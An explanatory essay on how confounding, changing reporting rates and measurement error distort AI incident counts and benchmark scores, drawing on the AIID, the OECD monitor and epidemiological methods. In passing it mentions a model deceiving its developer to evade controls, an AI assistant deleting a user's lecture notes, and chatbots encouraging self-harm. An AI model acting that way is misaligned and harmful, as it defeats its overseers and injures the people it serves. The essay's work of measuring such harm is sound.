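# Sensitivity of AI incident and capability statistics to unmeasured confounding and measurement error

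## AI incident counts and capability scores as stand-ins for what cannot be observed

Most statistics about artificial intelligence (AI) are incident statistics or capability statistics. Incident statistics count publicly reported occasions on which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Capability statistics score how well AI systems do on set tasks. People who quote these figures usually want to know how much harm AI does and what AI systems can do. Nobody can observe either directly, so analysts use incident counts and capability scores as proxies, which are recorded quantities that stand in for unobserved ones.

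Any claim based on a proxy depends on assumptions about what determines the proxy's value. Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong those assumptions can be before the claim no longer holds. For example, a reader could easily conclude from the published incident counts that AI did more harm in 2025 than in 2023. A sensitivity analysis would calculate how much more thorough reporting must have become to explain the whole rise without any increase in harm.

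### The published counts

The most familiar series comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Stanford University's annual AI Index takes its incident figures from the AIID. The Index count for 2023 was 149. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives counts of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025 from the Index's 2026 edition, increases of 56% and 55%. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor with a quite different method. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

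Newer counts are higher still. Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, reviews its new entries every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Atherton's later reviews list 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, 109 for February to April, and 148 for May to July. Atherton found many of the 109 through concentrated searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European media. The incident numbers on the database's front page had reached 1828 by 16 November 2026, so up to 210 more entries could have been added in the three and a half months after the July cut-off. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had recorded a total of about 18,935 incidents and hazards by 12 November.

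These quarterly figures, though, count the entries editors made in the quarter, not the events that happened in it. Of the 122 incidents on Atherton's list for May to July 2026 (Incidents 1471 to 1592), only 41 are dated within those three months. Another 37 date from 2025, so the total for 2025 has grown by at least a tenth since the Index published its figure of 362. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that editors keep revising past years. The number of recorded incidents for 2025 therefore depends on when someone looks it up. TechRound reported a count of 346, which the news site Cybernews had made from the same database.

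### How entries get into the databases

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one, or falls outside the definition. Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the collection in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) and found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had sent a single report. The few who had sent hundreds included current and former editors of the database. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) similarly accepts public submissions of news and trade reports, which editors review.

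The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups with an AI tag. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (harm that could plausibly follow) and unrelated events. The individual articles are then sorted the same way, and their labels can outvote the group's label. Another model merges duplicates. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter as a separate event.

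This procedure dates from November 2024. Before that the monitor used older machine-learning methods, and the OECD has been re-annotating the earlier entries to match. Until that work is complete, a comparison across the change compares two instruments as well as two periods. (The same page gives the monitor's yield as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 300 and 900 a month. Only the lower rate is anywhere near the published monthly counts.)

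Entries also vary greatly in what they represent. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm's output. The scandal can be counted as one incident or as one for each family. In the OECD's list for early November 2026, one entry is about a law professor who recovered lecture notes that an AI assistant had deleted, and another is about a survey in which 19.1% of US workers who had lost their jobs to AI were later asked to return. Each adds one to the count. The list also includes, as a hazard, a lobbying effort against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

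All three collections therefore depend on somebody publishing an account and on a person or program picking it up. The entries from Kosovo show how much the second step can matter. While looking into manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton decided to work backwards through local coverage for incidents that had received little attention abroad. At least 15 of the quarter's 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred.

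### What a rising count could mean

Write R for recorded incidents and H for harm events, the things that actually happened. Let N be the amount of use, in miles, messages or users, let h be the number of harm events per unit of use, and let p be the reporting probability, the share of harm events that end up in the database. If no entry is false and each entry stands for one event, then

R = N × h × p, where N × h = H.

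The published series contains only R. Between 2023 and 2025, R grew by a factor of 362/149, or 2.43, and any growth factors for N, h and p that multiply to 2.43 fit that increase exactly. The table gives some examples. Apart from the two incident counts, every number in it is invented for illustration.

| Illustrative scenario | Uses (millions) | Harm events per million uses | Harm events | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
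|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, starting point | 1,000 | 1.49 | 1,490 | 10% | 149 |
| 2025, harm per use grows | 1,000 | 3.62 | 3,620 | 10% | 362 |
| 2025, use grows | 2,430 | 1.49 | 3,620 | 10% | 362 |
| 2025, reporting grows | 1,000 | 1.49 | 1,490 | 24.3% | 362 |
| 2025, harm per use halves | 3,000 | 0.745 | 2,235 | 16.2% | 362 |

In the last row, each use of AI has become half as dangerous, but use has tripled and reporting has improved somewhat. The chart in the AI Index therefore looks the same as it would if use and reporting had not changed and each use had become more than twice as dangerous.

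"More harm" also means different things across the rows. If use alone grew, there were 2.43 times as many harm events, but the risk in any one use did not change. Whether AI "became more harmful" therefore depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, which researchers state before they choose a method. The estimand could be the number of harm events worldwide in 2025 divided by the number in 2023, or the same ratio per million uses. An insurer pricing a single deployment needs the ratio per use, while a hospital planning for casualties needs the total.

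On its monitor, the OECD instead compares incidents with all AI news, and notes that their share has fallen even though they seem to get more media attention. This weakens the simplest alarming reading of the incident count, since it suggests that a good part of the rise accompanies a general rise in writing about AI. It doesn't show whether harm per use has changed, because if news about AI grew faster than use of AI, the share could fall while each use became riskier. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) limits itself to coverage, sorting media reports into 14 themes and tracking which ones gain or lose coverage relative to the others.

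### What a capability score is

Capability scores look more like measurements than incident counts do, because they come from tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. The score measures performance on those tasks under those test conditions, and any claim about what the system can do in an office or a laboratory is an inference from it.

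A composite capability index combines scores from many benchmarks. One common method assumes that each system has a single ability, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the published scores at once. This method can place systems that never took the same test on one scale, but it assumes that one number describes ability well enough.

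A time horizon measures an AI system's capability in units of human working time. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve for how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours. Sources of error in the horizon include the human timings and the choice of tasks.

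Capability scores can also depend on who runs the test. Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, who chair the AI Index, write in the 2026 edition that "independent testing does not always confirm what developers report" (quoted by Help Net Security). Developers also publish results on capability benchmarks much more consistently than on safety benchmarks. An analyst who wants to relate capability to harm therefore has fairly complete data on capability, the supposed cause, but patchy data on anything that might show how safe each system is.

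### Reading a causal graph

To determine which errors matter for a claim, an analyst needs to write down which variables may affect which others. A causal graph is a diagram that does this with arrows that never form a loop, each meaning that one variable may directly affect another. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect, while a drawn arrow allows for an effect of any size, including a tiny one.

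A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Some paths carry an association, meaning that knowing one end helps to predict the other, and some don't. It depends on what happens in the middle, and there are only three possible middles. The simplest is a chain:

```
Capability  →  Use  →  Harm events
```

More capable systems attract more users, and more use brings more harm. Capability therefore affects harm through use, which produces an association between the two. Comparing only systems with equal use removes the association along this path. Whether that comparison is appropriate depends on the estimand, because it excludes part of the full effect of capability on harm.

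With the arrows pointing outwards, the middle variable is a common cause:

```
Capability  ←  Investment  →  Harm events
```

Suppose investment funds both better models and rushed deployments, and capability itself has no effect on harm. Years of heavy investment will still show both high capability and much harm. This is an example of confounding, in which the supposed cause and the outcome share a common cause that produces an association between them that is not the effect of one on the other. Comparing years with equal investment would remove this association, but that requires a record of investment. If the data lack one, investment is an unmeasured common cause, or unmeasured confounder, conventionally written U.

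Unmeasured confounding is well documented in medicine. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of US insurance claims in which the link between a common class of antidepressants and hip fractures looked weaker once the researchers had collected extra data on smoking and other factors that claims records hardly cover.

When the arrows point inwards, the middle is a common effect, and the rule turns around:

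```
Severity of harm  →  Entry in database  ←  Fame of developer
```

Severity and fame may be unrelated, and this path carries no association between them if the analyst looks at all harm events. It carries one when the analyst selects on their common effect, press coverage. Suppose there are 400 harm events, 100 for each combination of severe or minor harm with a famous or an obscure developer, and the press covers an event if the harm is severe or the developer is famous. Half of all events are severe for both kinds of developer. However, the database receives 200 events from famous developers, half of them severe, and 100 from obscure ones, all of them severe. Someone who studies only the database will wrongly conclude that obscure developers build more dangerous systems.

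Epidemiologists call this selection bias, and it is hard to avoid in incident data because a database contains only the incidents selected for it. The same principles apply to larger graphs. A path with several middle variables carries an association only if none of them blocks it, and selecting on a consequence of a common effect works partly like selecting on the common effect itself.

### The two assumptions, and why more of the same data cannot check them

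Suppose someone finds that capability scores and incident counts rise together and concludes that capability causes harm. Even if the correlation is not due to chance, this conclusion assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that nothing outside the data affects both capability and harm. It also assumes that there is no measurement error, which is the difference between a proxy and the quantity it stands for. Measurement error in categories, such as "incident" or "hazard", is usually called misclassification.

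The assumption about measurement error is stricter than some claims require. Error is non-differential when it does not depend on the other variables under study, for instance when a database misses nine in ten harm events regardless of which system caused them. Brown and colleagues note that non-differential misclassification of a two-valued variable usually biases an estimate towards no effect, but that the ratio of two risks is still correct if the error is in the outcome and the records contain no false positives. In the formula above, p cancels if it is the same in both years, so R₂/R₁ equals H₂/H₁ however small p is. That most harm goes unreported is therefore a weak objection to a trend in incidents. A critic has to argue that the unreported share changed, or that false entries did.

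Differential error does more damage. Brown and colleagues give the example of mothers of children with a congenital malformation, who may remember the medicines they took in pregnancy differently from other mothers. The AI counterpart would be journalists reporting a failure of the newest, most capable model more readily than the same failure in an older one. If two models each cause 1,000 harm events, and 5% of the older model's and 15% of the newer one's reach the database (illustrative figures), the database will contain 50 incidents for the older model and 150 for the newer one, so greater capability will appear to triple harm even though it had no effect.

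A larger database would give a more precise estimate of the product N × h × p, but it would not separate p from the other two factors. If chance were the only source of error, a year with 362 entries would have a standard error of about 19, or 5%, and a hundred times as many entries would reduce the relative error to about 0.5%. Similarly, data on more years or more models would give a more precise estimate of the association between capability and incidents, but would not make it easier to tell how much of that association is due to an unmeasured common cause, U. Brown and colleagues trace all these biases to missing information. Other kinds of information would help, such as records of use, an independent and better record of some of the same events, or a measurement of the common cause.

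Without such information, an analyst can still assign values to the unknown quantities and recompute the result under each, or push one quantity to its extreme and see which conclusions still hold. These quantities, which the data cannot reveal, are called sensitivity parameters ("bias parameters" in Brown and colleagues). In the AIID series, for example, better reporting alone could explain the rise from 149 to 362 only if p, the share of harm events the database catches, had risen by a factor of 2.43. Since p cannot exceed 1, harm events must have increased if the database already caught more than 41% of them in 2023. If it caught 10%, a rise to 24% would be enough to explain the change. No one has shown that it caught anything close to 41%, and Our World in Data describes the series as a likely undercount, so this bound does little to rule out better reporting as the full explanation.

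Epidemiologists have long used calculations like this, and several recent guidelines on designing drug-safety studies include them. Brown and colleagues concede, however, that even in epidemiology researchers quantify systematic error less often than random error and tend to mention it in words as a limitation. Researchers working with AI incident data are only beginning to do more than mention such error. Richards and colleagues, for instance, write that sampling bias heavily affects the AIID's statistics, and deal with it by comparing similar incidents within the database that did and did not draw a response.

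## Stating the causal question and drawing the graph

Analysts have to decide exactly what a claim means before they can tell which errors threaten it. The claim that AI incidents are getting worse, for example, has several possible meanings, and each needs different data. It could mean that recorded harm is rising, that total harm is rising, or that each use of AI does more harm than before. It could also mean that a particular cause, such as greater capability, more automation or a new law, changes the amount of harm.

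| Question | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Is recorded harm rising? | Recorded incidents (R), under a definition that stays the same |
| Is total harm rising? | R, and any change in the reporting probability (p) |
| Is harm per use rising? | R, any change in p, and the amount of use (N) |
| Does a given cause change harm? | All of these, a record of the cause, and a record of whatever affects both the cause and harm |

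The answers can differ a lot, as they do for self-driving cars in the United States. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 in the records of the US road-safety regulator, which requires operators to report certain crashes. It estimates that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Recorded crashes almost doubled, and total crashes probably rose a lot too, since operators had little choice about reporting, but the risk per mile fell by roughly 40%. The cause of the fall is still unclear. The software may have improved, or the operators may have sent more of their cars onto easier roads.

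Causal questions can require data that incident databases hardly contain. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), for example, is about whether more automation makes a failure more likely to end in harm. Answering that requires knowing how many failures there were, including those that people caught in time. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting such near misses, but reporting in healthcare AI and content moderation is less standardised.

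### A template for the question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst fills in the sentence "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject is whoever or whatever is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, and the risk event is the harm to count.

In their main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot that encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Mengesha and colleagues estimate about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with about 2.4 million and 4 million harmful ones among them. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about a third while the total rose. (These estimates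 extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, which is a big assumption.)

Small changes to the question's wording can change the answer or make the question unanswerable. If the subjects were teenagers and the risk event was a completed suicide, few database entries would match fully and many would match partly, which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a sign that a question may be too narrow. The choice of opportunity matters just as much. For voice-cloning fraud, they found a usable figure only for the general population, not for the people fraudsters target, and they call the result a rather weak denominator.

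SORT is modelled on PICO, a template from evidence-based medicine that stands for patient or problem, intervention, comparison and outcome. SORT has no slot for an intervention or a comparison, so it suits questions about trends better than questions about causes. To make the chatbot example causal, an analyst has to add both by asking how many fewer harmful conversations there would have been in 2025 if every chatbot had responded as well as ChatGPT's October 2025 version. Mengesha and colleagues put that version's rate of undesirable responses at about 8%, based on OpenAI's tests. At that rate, about 1 million of the 12 million conversations would have been harmful, instead of 4 million. This estimate cannot be derived from the yearly totals alone, and it depends on the assumption that the test results carry over to real conversations and other companies' chatbots.

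The analyst should also say which population the answer applies to. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) discusses a company that checks its hiring for discrimination using only its own applicants. The company can pass the check because its past discrimination has taught women not to apply. An incident rate among a chatbot's current users has a similar problem if people stop using the chatbot after it harms them.

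### The incident graph

*How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of methods, relays advice to draw the graph first as if every variable were perfectly measured, then add measurement error. In the first version for incidents, the harm rate (harm events per unit of use) and the amount of use each have an arrow to harm events.

The analyst next adds the stages between a harm event and a database entry. Mengesha and colleagues list six: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Finally, the analyst adds the factors that affect those stages. Detection effort makes people more likely to notice a harm and keep a record of it. Public attention makes people more likely to blame an AI system, report the event and submit the report to a database.

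```
Harm rate  →  Harm events (H)  ←  Use
                     ↓
                 Detection     ←  Detection effort
                     ↓
                Attribution    ←  Public attention
                     ↓
                 Recording     ←  Detection effort
                     ↓
                 Disclosure    ←  Public attention
                     ↓
                  Capture      ←  Public attention
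                     ↓
                   Scope
                     ↓
           Recorded incidents (R)
```

Mengesha and colleagues give a fatal self-driving crash as an example of an incident likely to reach a database, and a biased credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country as an example of one that is not. The table shows both incidents at each stage, with some details filled in for illustration.

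| Stage | Fatal crash of a self-driving car | Credit model that penalises certain postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | Someone has died in the street | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | The car had no human driver | Applicants blame their income or the bank's staff |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The police and the operator both keep records | The bank replaces the model without ever naming the pattern |
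| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates | The bank has no reason to publish, and no applicant can afford to sue |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | Many English-language outlets cover the crash | No journalist has written a report to pick up |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | A death counts under any common definition | A general complaint may not count as a distinct incident |

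The pass rates at each stage multiply. For illustration, if 90% of events of some kind get through each stage, 53% reach the database, but if half get through each stage, fewer than 2% reach it. Using one reporting probability for all harms therefore hides large differences between kinds of harm, and an analyst may need a separate graph for each kind.

There is some evidence on the individual stages. On detection, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so even companies with monitoring systems rely partly on people noticing problems. On disclosure, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems but have poor incentives to share some of what they find. They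 also rarely comment in public. Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of new AIID incidents had an official response after the database started recording such responses. On capture, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues checked, and most contributors send in what they happen to read.

The scope stage depends on how an incident is defined. The European Union's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if harm has occurred, while the AIID also accepts near harm. California's law on frontier AI includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AIID has a separate category, the "variant",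 for an event with similar causes and harms to one it already lists.

The diagram still lacks two arrows. One runs directly from public attention to recorded incidents, because some entries don't correspond to a single harm event. In the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw entries increased almost tenfold, but four individual cases are too few to infer much about a trend.

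The other missing arrow runs from use to public attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI agents, warns that attention to AI brings more reports into the AIID, creating a spurious correlation between reports and growth in use. It also describes an opposite effect, in which each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The graph allows for both, since an arrow can stand for a positive or a negative effect.

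### The capability graph

The capability graph has no long chain of stages, but several arrows point to the score.

```
Ability                      →  Score
Elicitation effort           →  Score
Prior sight of test items    →  Score
Scoring rules                →  Score
```

The analyst wants to know how able a system is. Elicitation effort is the work testers put into getting a system's best performance, for example by improving the instructions, providing tools or allowing several attempts. Scoring rules determine whether an answer that is nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, earns credit. If testers change the elicitation effort or the scoring rules between two equally able systems, the scores can differ.

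Prior sight means that the test questions, or something very close to them, were in the training data. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) cites several studies in which language models did better on problems released before their training cutoff than on later ones. Models would show this gap if they had seen the older problems, but also if the newer problems were harder. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that its analyses are correlational. To test the effect directly, researchers would have to remove the leaked examples, retrain the model and see whether its score fell, which is expensive. Later work such as *LeakScale* (2026) explicitly treats the effect of benchmark exposure as a causal question.

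The four causes of the score are probably also related. A model trained on more of the web will probably be more able and have seen more of the test. The amount of training data is therefore a common cause, with arrows to both ability and prior sight of the test. A gap in scores between a large and a small model may then overstate the gap in ability.

An arrow to harm should normally start at a system's ability, not at the score that measures it. Hernán and Cole (2009) make a similar point about body mass index in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*: a number calculated from someone's height and weight cannot damage their health, although the body fat it stands for can. The score itself may lead to harm if customers choose a system because of its published score, since the score then affects use. The graph that joins capability to incidents should therefore include an arrow from score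 to use.

### Four structures of measurement error

In a study of capability and harm, anything besides ability that affects the capability score causes error in the score, and anything besides harm events that affects the incident count causes error in the count. Hernán and Cole classify such pairs of errors by whether they are dependent and whether they are differential. The errors are independent if they have no common cause, so that one does not help predict the other, and dependent otherwise. They are differential if true harm affects the error in the score or true ability affects the error in the count.

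The medical examples in the table concern whether statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, damage the liver or are associated with dementia.

| Structure | Medical example from Hernán and Cole | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, non-differential | Haphazard data-entry mistakes affect the records of both drug use and liver damage | Test scores vary by chance from run to run, and editors overlook news stories at random |
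| Dependent, non-differential | Patients report both their drugs and their illnesses from memory, and some have poor memories | Testers and journalists both pay more attention to famous developers |
| Independent, differential | Doctors who suspect statins watch the livers of statin patients more closely, or dementia affects what patients remember taking | Users find a more able system's mistakes harder to spot, or a serious incident leads testers to re-examine a system and find abilities they had missed |
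| Dependent, differential | A combination of the above | Fame affects both errors, and users also find an able system's mistakes harder to spot |

Dependent errors can create an association between measured capability and recorded harm even when the true values are unrelated. Suppose two systems are equally capable and each causes 100 harm events, but one has a famous developer and the other an obscure one. Testers work harder on the famous developer's system, so it scores 60 and the other scores 50. Journalists report 20 of the first system's harm events and 5 of the second's. In these invented data, the system with the higher score has four times as many recorded harm events.

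Differential error is a particular problem when the supposed cause is a law. A law that requires companies to report incidents may make them more careful, but it also makes the record more complete. If it reduced harm events by a fifth and doubled the share of them recorded in the database (again illustrative), recorded incidents would rise by 60%, and the law would appear to have made AI more dangerous.

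According to Hernán and Cole, measurement error causes bias with only one notable exception. If the supposed cause has no effect and the errors are independent and non-differential, the measured association will also be zero. In all other cases, the error can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. Even independent and non-differential errors can reverse a trend if the measured value does not rise steadily with the true one. This could happen with AI if the most able systems also had the strictest safeguards and scored lower than less able systems because they refused some of the test questions.

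### Whether to adjust for search interest

An analyst adjusts for a variable by comparing only cases in which it has the same value, then averaging the comparisons. Analysts may want to adjust for Google search interest because the data is free, goes back years and seems to track public attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes it in an analysis of deepfake incidents. Whether analysts should adjust for it depends on why search interest and recorded incidents rise together.

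Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the spread of deepfake tools increases harm, and has the following invented data for 20 months.

| | Months with low search interest | Months with high search interest | Average recorded incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools scarce | 8 months, 10 incidents in each | 2 months, 30 incidents in each | 14 |
| Tools widespread | 2 months, 10 incidents in each | 8 months, 30 incidents in each | 26 |

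There are nearly twice as many incidents in months when the tools are widespread, but this difference disappears after adjusting for search interest. Every month with low search interest has 10 incidents and every month with high search interest has 30, however common the tools are. We still have to decide whether to believe the adjusted or the unadjusted result.

One possibility is that publicity about deepfakes leads people to download the tools and leads journalists to report more incidents, with search interest as a measure of the publicity:

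```
Tools  ←  Publicity  →  Reporting  →  Recorded incidents
              ↓
       Search interest
```

For example, 100 harm events might then occur every month, with 10% entering the database when publicity is low and 30% when it is high. The tools don't change the number of harm events in this case, and the adjusted result is correct.

It is also possible that people search for deepfakes because deepfakes have harmed someone:

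```
Tools  →  Harm events  →  Recorded incidents
              ↓
       Search interest
```

In this case, 10% of harm events might enter the database every month, with 100 harm events in some months and 300 in others. Average monthly harm rises from 140 events when tools are scarce to 260 when they are widespread. The unadjusted result is correct. Adjusting for search interest removes a real effect, because months with the same search interest have the same amount of harm.

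Both explanations fit every number in the table, so no statistical test on these data can decide between them. *Causal Knowledge as a Prerequisite for Confounding Evaluation* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and colleagues, 2002) discusses the same problem in a study of folic acid and birth defects, where common strategies for choosing what to adjust for rely mostly on statistical criteria. For deepfakes, deciding between the explanations requires evidence from outside the table, such as the dates on which searches and incidents rose or an independent record of harm.

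Adjusting can also create an association where there was none. If new tools and harmful deepfakes both make people search, search interest is a common effect of the two, which *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* calls a "collider". Adjusting for it will make the tools look protective even if they have no effect on harm, because among months with high search interest, those with widespread tools will tend to have less harm. Studying only the incidents that the press covers misleads in the same way.

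Publicity probably leads to more incident reports, and incidents probably lead to more searches. An analyst could adjust for the previous month's search interest, which this month's incidents cannot have caused. This is only a partial fix, because last month's harm may have led to last month's searches, and whatever caused that harm may still be present.

Even if publicity is the whole explanation, search interest will measure it only roughly. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) shows that adjusting for an imperfect measure of a common cause leaves the path through that cause open, however large the sample. In the deepfake example, suppose search interest matches publicity in four months out of five. The unadjusted difference between scarce and widespread tools is 12 incidents a month, all of it spurious, and adjusting for search interest reduces it only to about 9.

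Pearl also gives a remedy for cases in which the analyst knows how often the measure is wrong. Let ε be the probability that search interest is low when publicity is high, and δ the probability that it is high when publicity is low. Then

true share of high-publicity months = (share of high-search months − δ) / (1 − ε − δ).

With both error rates at 0.2, search interest is high in 32% of the months with scarce tools, and the formula gives (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 20%, which is the true share. Applying the same kind of correction to the incident counts removes the spurious difference completely. The formula fails if ε and δ add to 1, because search interest then carries no information about publicity.

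Pearl notes that the corrected estimate varies more from sample to sample, and that it is biased if the assumed error rates are wrong. The simple version of the correction also requires the errors to be unrelated to the tools and to the incidents. If people search for a new tool out of curiosity, the analyst needs separate error rates for months with and without such tools. Nobody has published such error rates for search interest as a measure of how closely the press follows AI harm. More recent methods do not entirely avoid the problem. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026), for example, still assumes known error rates. According to *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016), analysts can sometimes work out the error rates from several measures of the same common cause, without outside data. A count of news articles about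 AI could serve as another measure of publicity, but news and searches influence each other, which makes the assumptions harder to justify.

### The size of the bias

A causal graph shows the structure of a bias but not its size, as Hernán and Cole point out. In the reporting example, publicity raises the share of harm events that enter the database from 10% to 30%, which makes widespread tools appear to increase incidents by 86%. If publicity raised the share only from 10% to 11%, the graph would be the same, but the spurious increase would be 6%. Fawkes and colleagues therefore follow the graph with a sensitivity parameter that controls the degree of bias, and calculate the range of possible results at each value.

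## Allowing for unreported and misclassified incidents

For a trend in incidents, the most useful sensitivity parameter is the change in the reporting probability, p, from one year to the other. Recorded incidents per unit of use, R/N, equal the harm rate h times p. Dividing the second year's figure by the first year's gives

(R₂/N₂) / (R₁/N₁) = (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁).

The recorded ratio is therefore the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the reporting probabilities. The same equation holds for totals, with R₂/R₁ on the left and H₂/H₁ in place of h₂/h₁. If p changed, the analyst has to divide the recorded ratio by the ratio of the reporting probabilities to recover the true ratio. If p stayed constant, it cancels, however small it is. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute numbers, as long as the biases are stable.

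### How much better reporting would have to be

The AIID count rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a ratio of 1.55. The tipping point for the claim that total harm rose is therefore a 55% increase in p, for example from 10% to 15.5%. If p rose by only 25%, harm still rose by 24%, and if p fell by 20%, harm almost doubled. If incidents enter the database independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.32 to 1.83, so even a 32% rise in p would make the counts compatible with no increase in harm.

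A 55% rise in p could come from many small changes. For example, p would rise by that much if the pass rate at each of the six stages between a harm event and a database entry improved by just under 8%.

A change in the mix of harms could also change the number of recorded incidents, because p is an average over all kinds of harm. Suppose 1,000 harm events occur every year, and the database records 5% of private ones, such as an unfair loan refusal, and 40% of public ones, such as a fake video of a politician (illustrative figures). With 800 private and 200 public events, it will contain 120 entries, and with 600 private and 400 public events, it will contain 190. Recorded incidents rise by 58%, although the total number of harm events and the share recorded of each kind stay the same. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating a separate trend for each kind of harm.

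The mix of recorded incidents has changed. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often in AIID entries before 2023, and that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving the other three combined.

People who know the data disagree about which way p has moved. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, which implies that p rose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers the same effect but suggests that a growing failure to report routine incidents heavily outweighs it, which would mean that p fell and the true rise is more than 55%. Neither estimates how much p changed. Atherton's view casts doubt on 55% as an estimate of the growth in harm, but p would have to have risen by at least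 55% for harm not to have grown at all.

The equation also assumes that each entry stands for one real event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which covers failures by AI agents (systems that act through tools instead of only answering questions), merged 602 candidate records into 487. Without the merging, the count would have been 24% too high. A constant rate of duplication cancels from a trend just as a constant p does, but the rate in the OECD's monitor may not be constant. Coverage of an incident can go on for months or years, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, far beyond the monitor's four-day window. The OECD tries to catch later articles by comparing each new event with the ten most similar entries and having a language model decide whether any of them belong together. Articles that this check misses become duplicate entries, so the number of entries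 per event will rise if stories start to run for longer.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who cannot defend any particular value of p can calculate the result for every value that seems possible and report the lowest and highest. These worst-case bounds are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes them for data from incident databases, where the interval for the true effect widens as the unreported fraction grows.

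The bounds are easiest to see for a share. Suppose a database contains a fraction p of all harm events and a share s of its entries involve physical injury. Perhaps none of the missing events involve injury, or perhaps all of them do. The true share must therefore lie between p × s and p × s + (1 − p). The width of this interval is 1 − p, however many entries the database has. If it catches 10% of events and 30% of its entries involve injury, the true share is somewhere between 3% and 93%. If it catches 80%, the range is 24% to 44%. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

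Missing details have the same effect as missing incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into one set of 9,001 incidents and tried to identify who had provided or deployed each system. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use, 1,706 had no named provider or deployer. A company that appears in 10% of all the malicious-use incidents could therefore have been involved in anything from 10% to 55% of them, even if the remaining records list every company involved. This makes rankings of companies by number of incidents very fragile.

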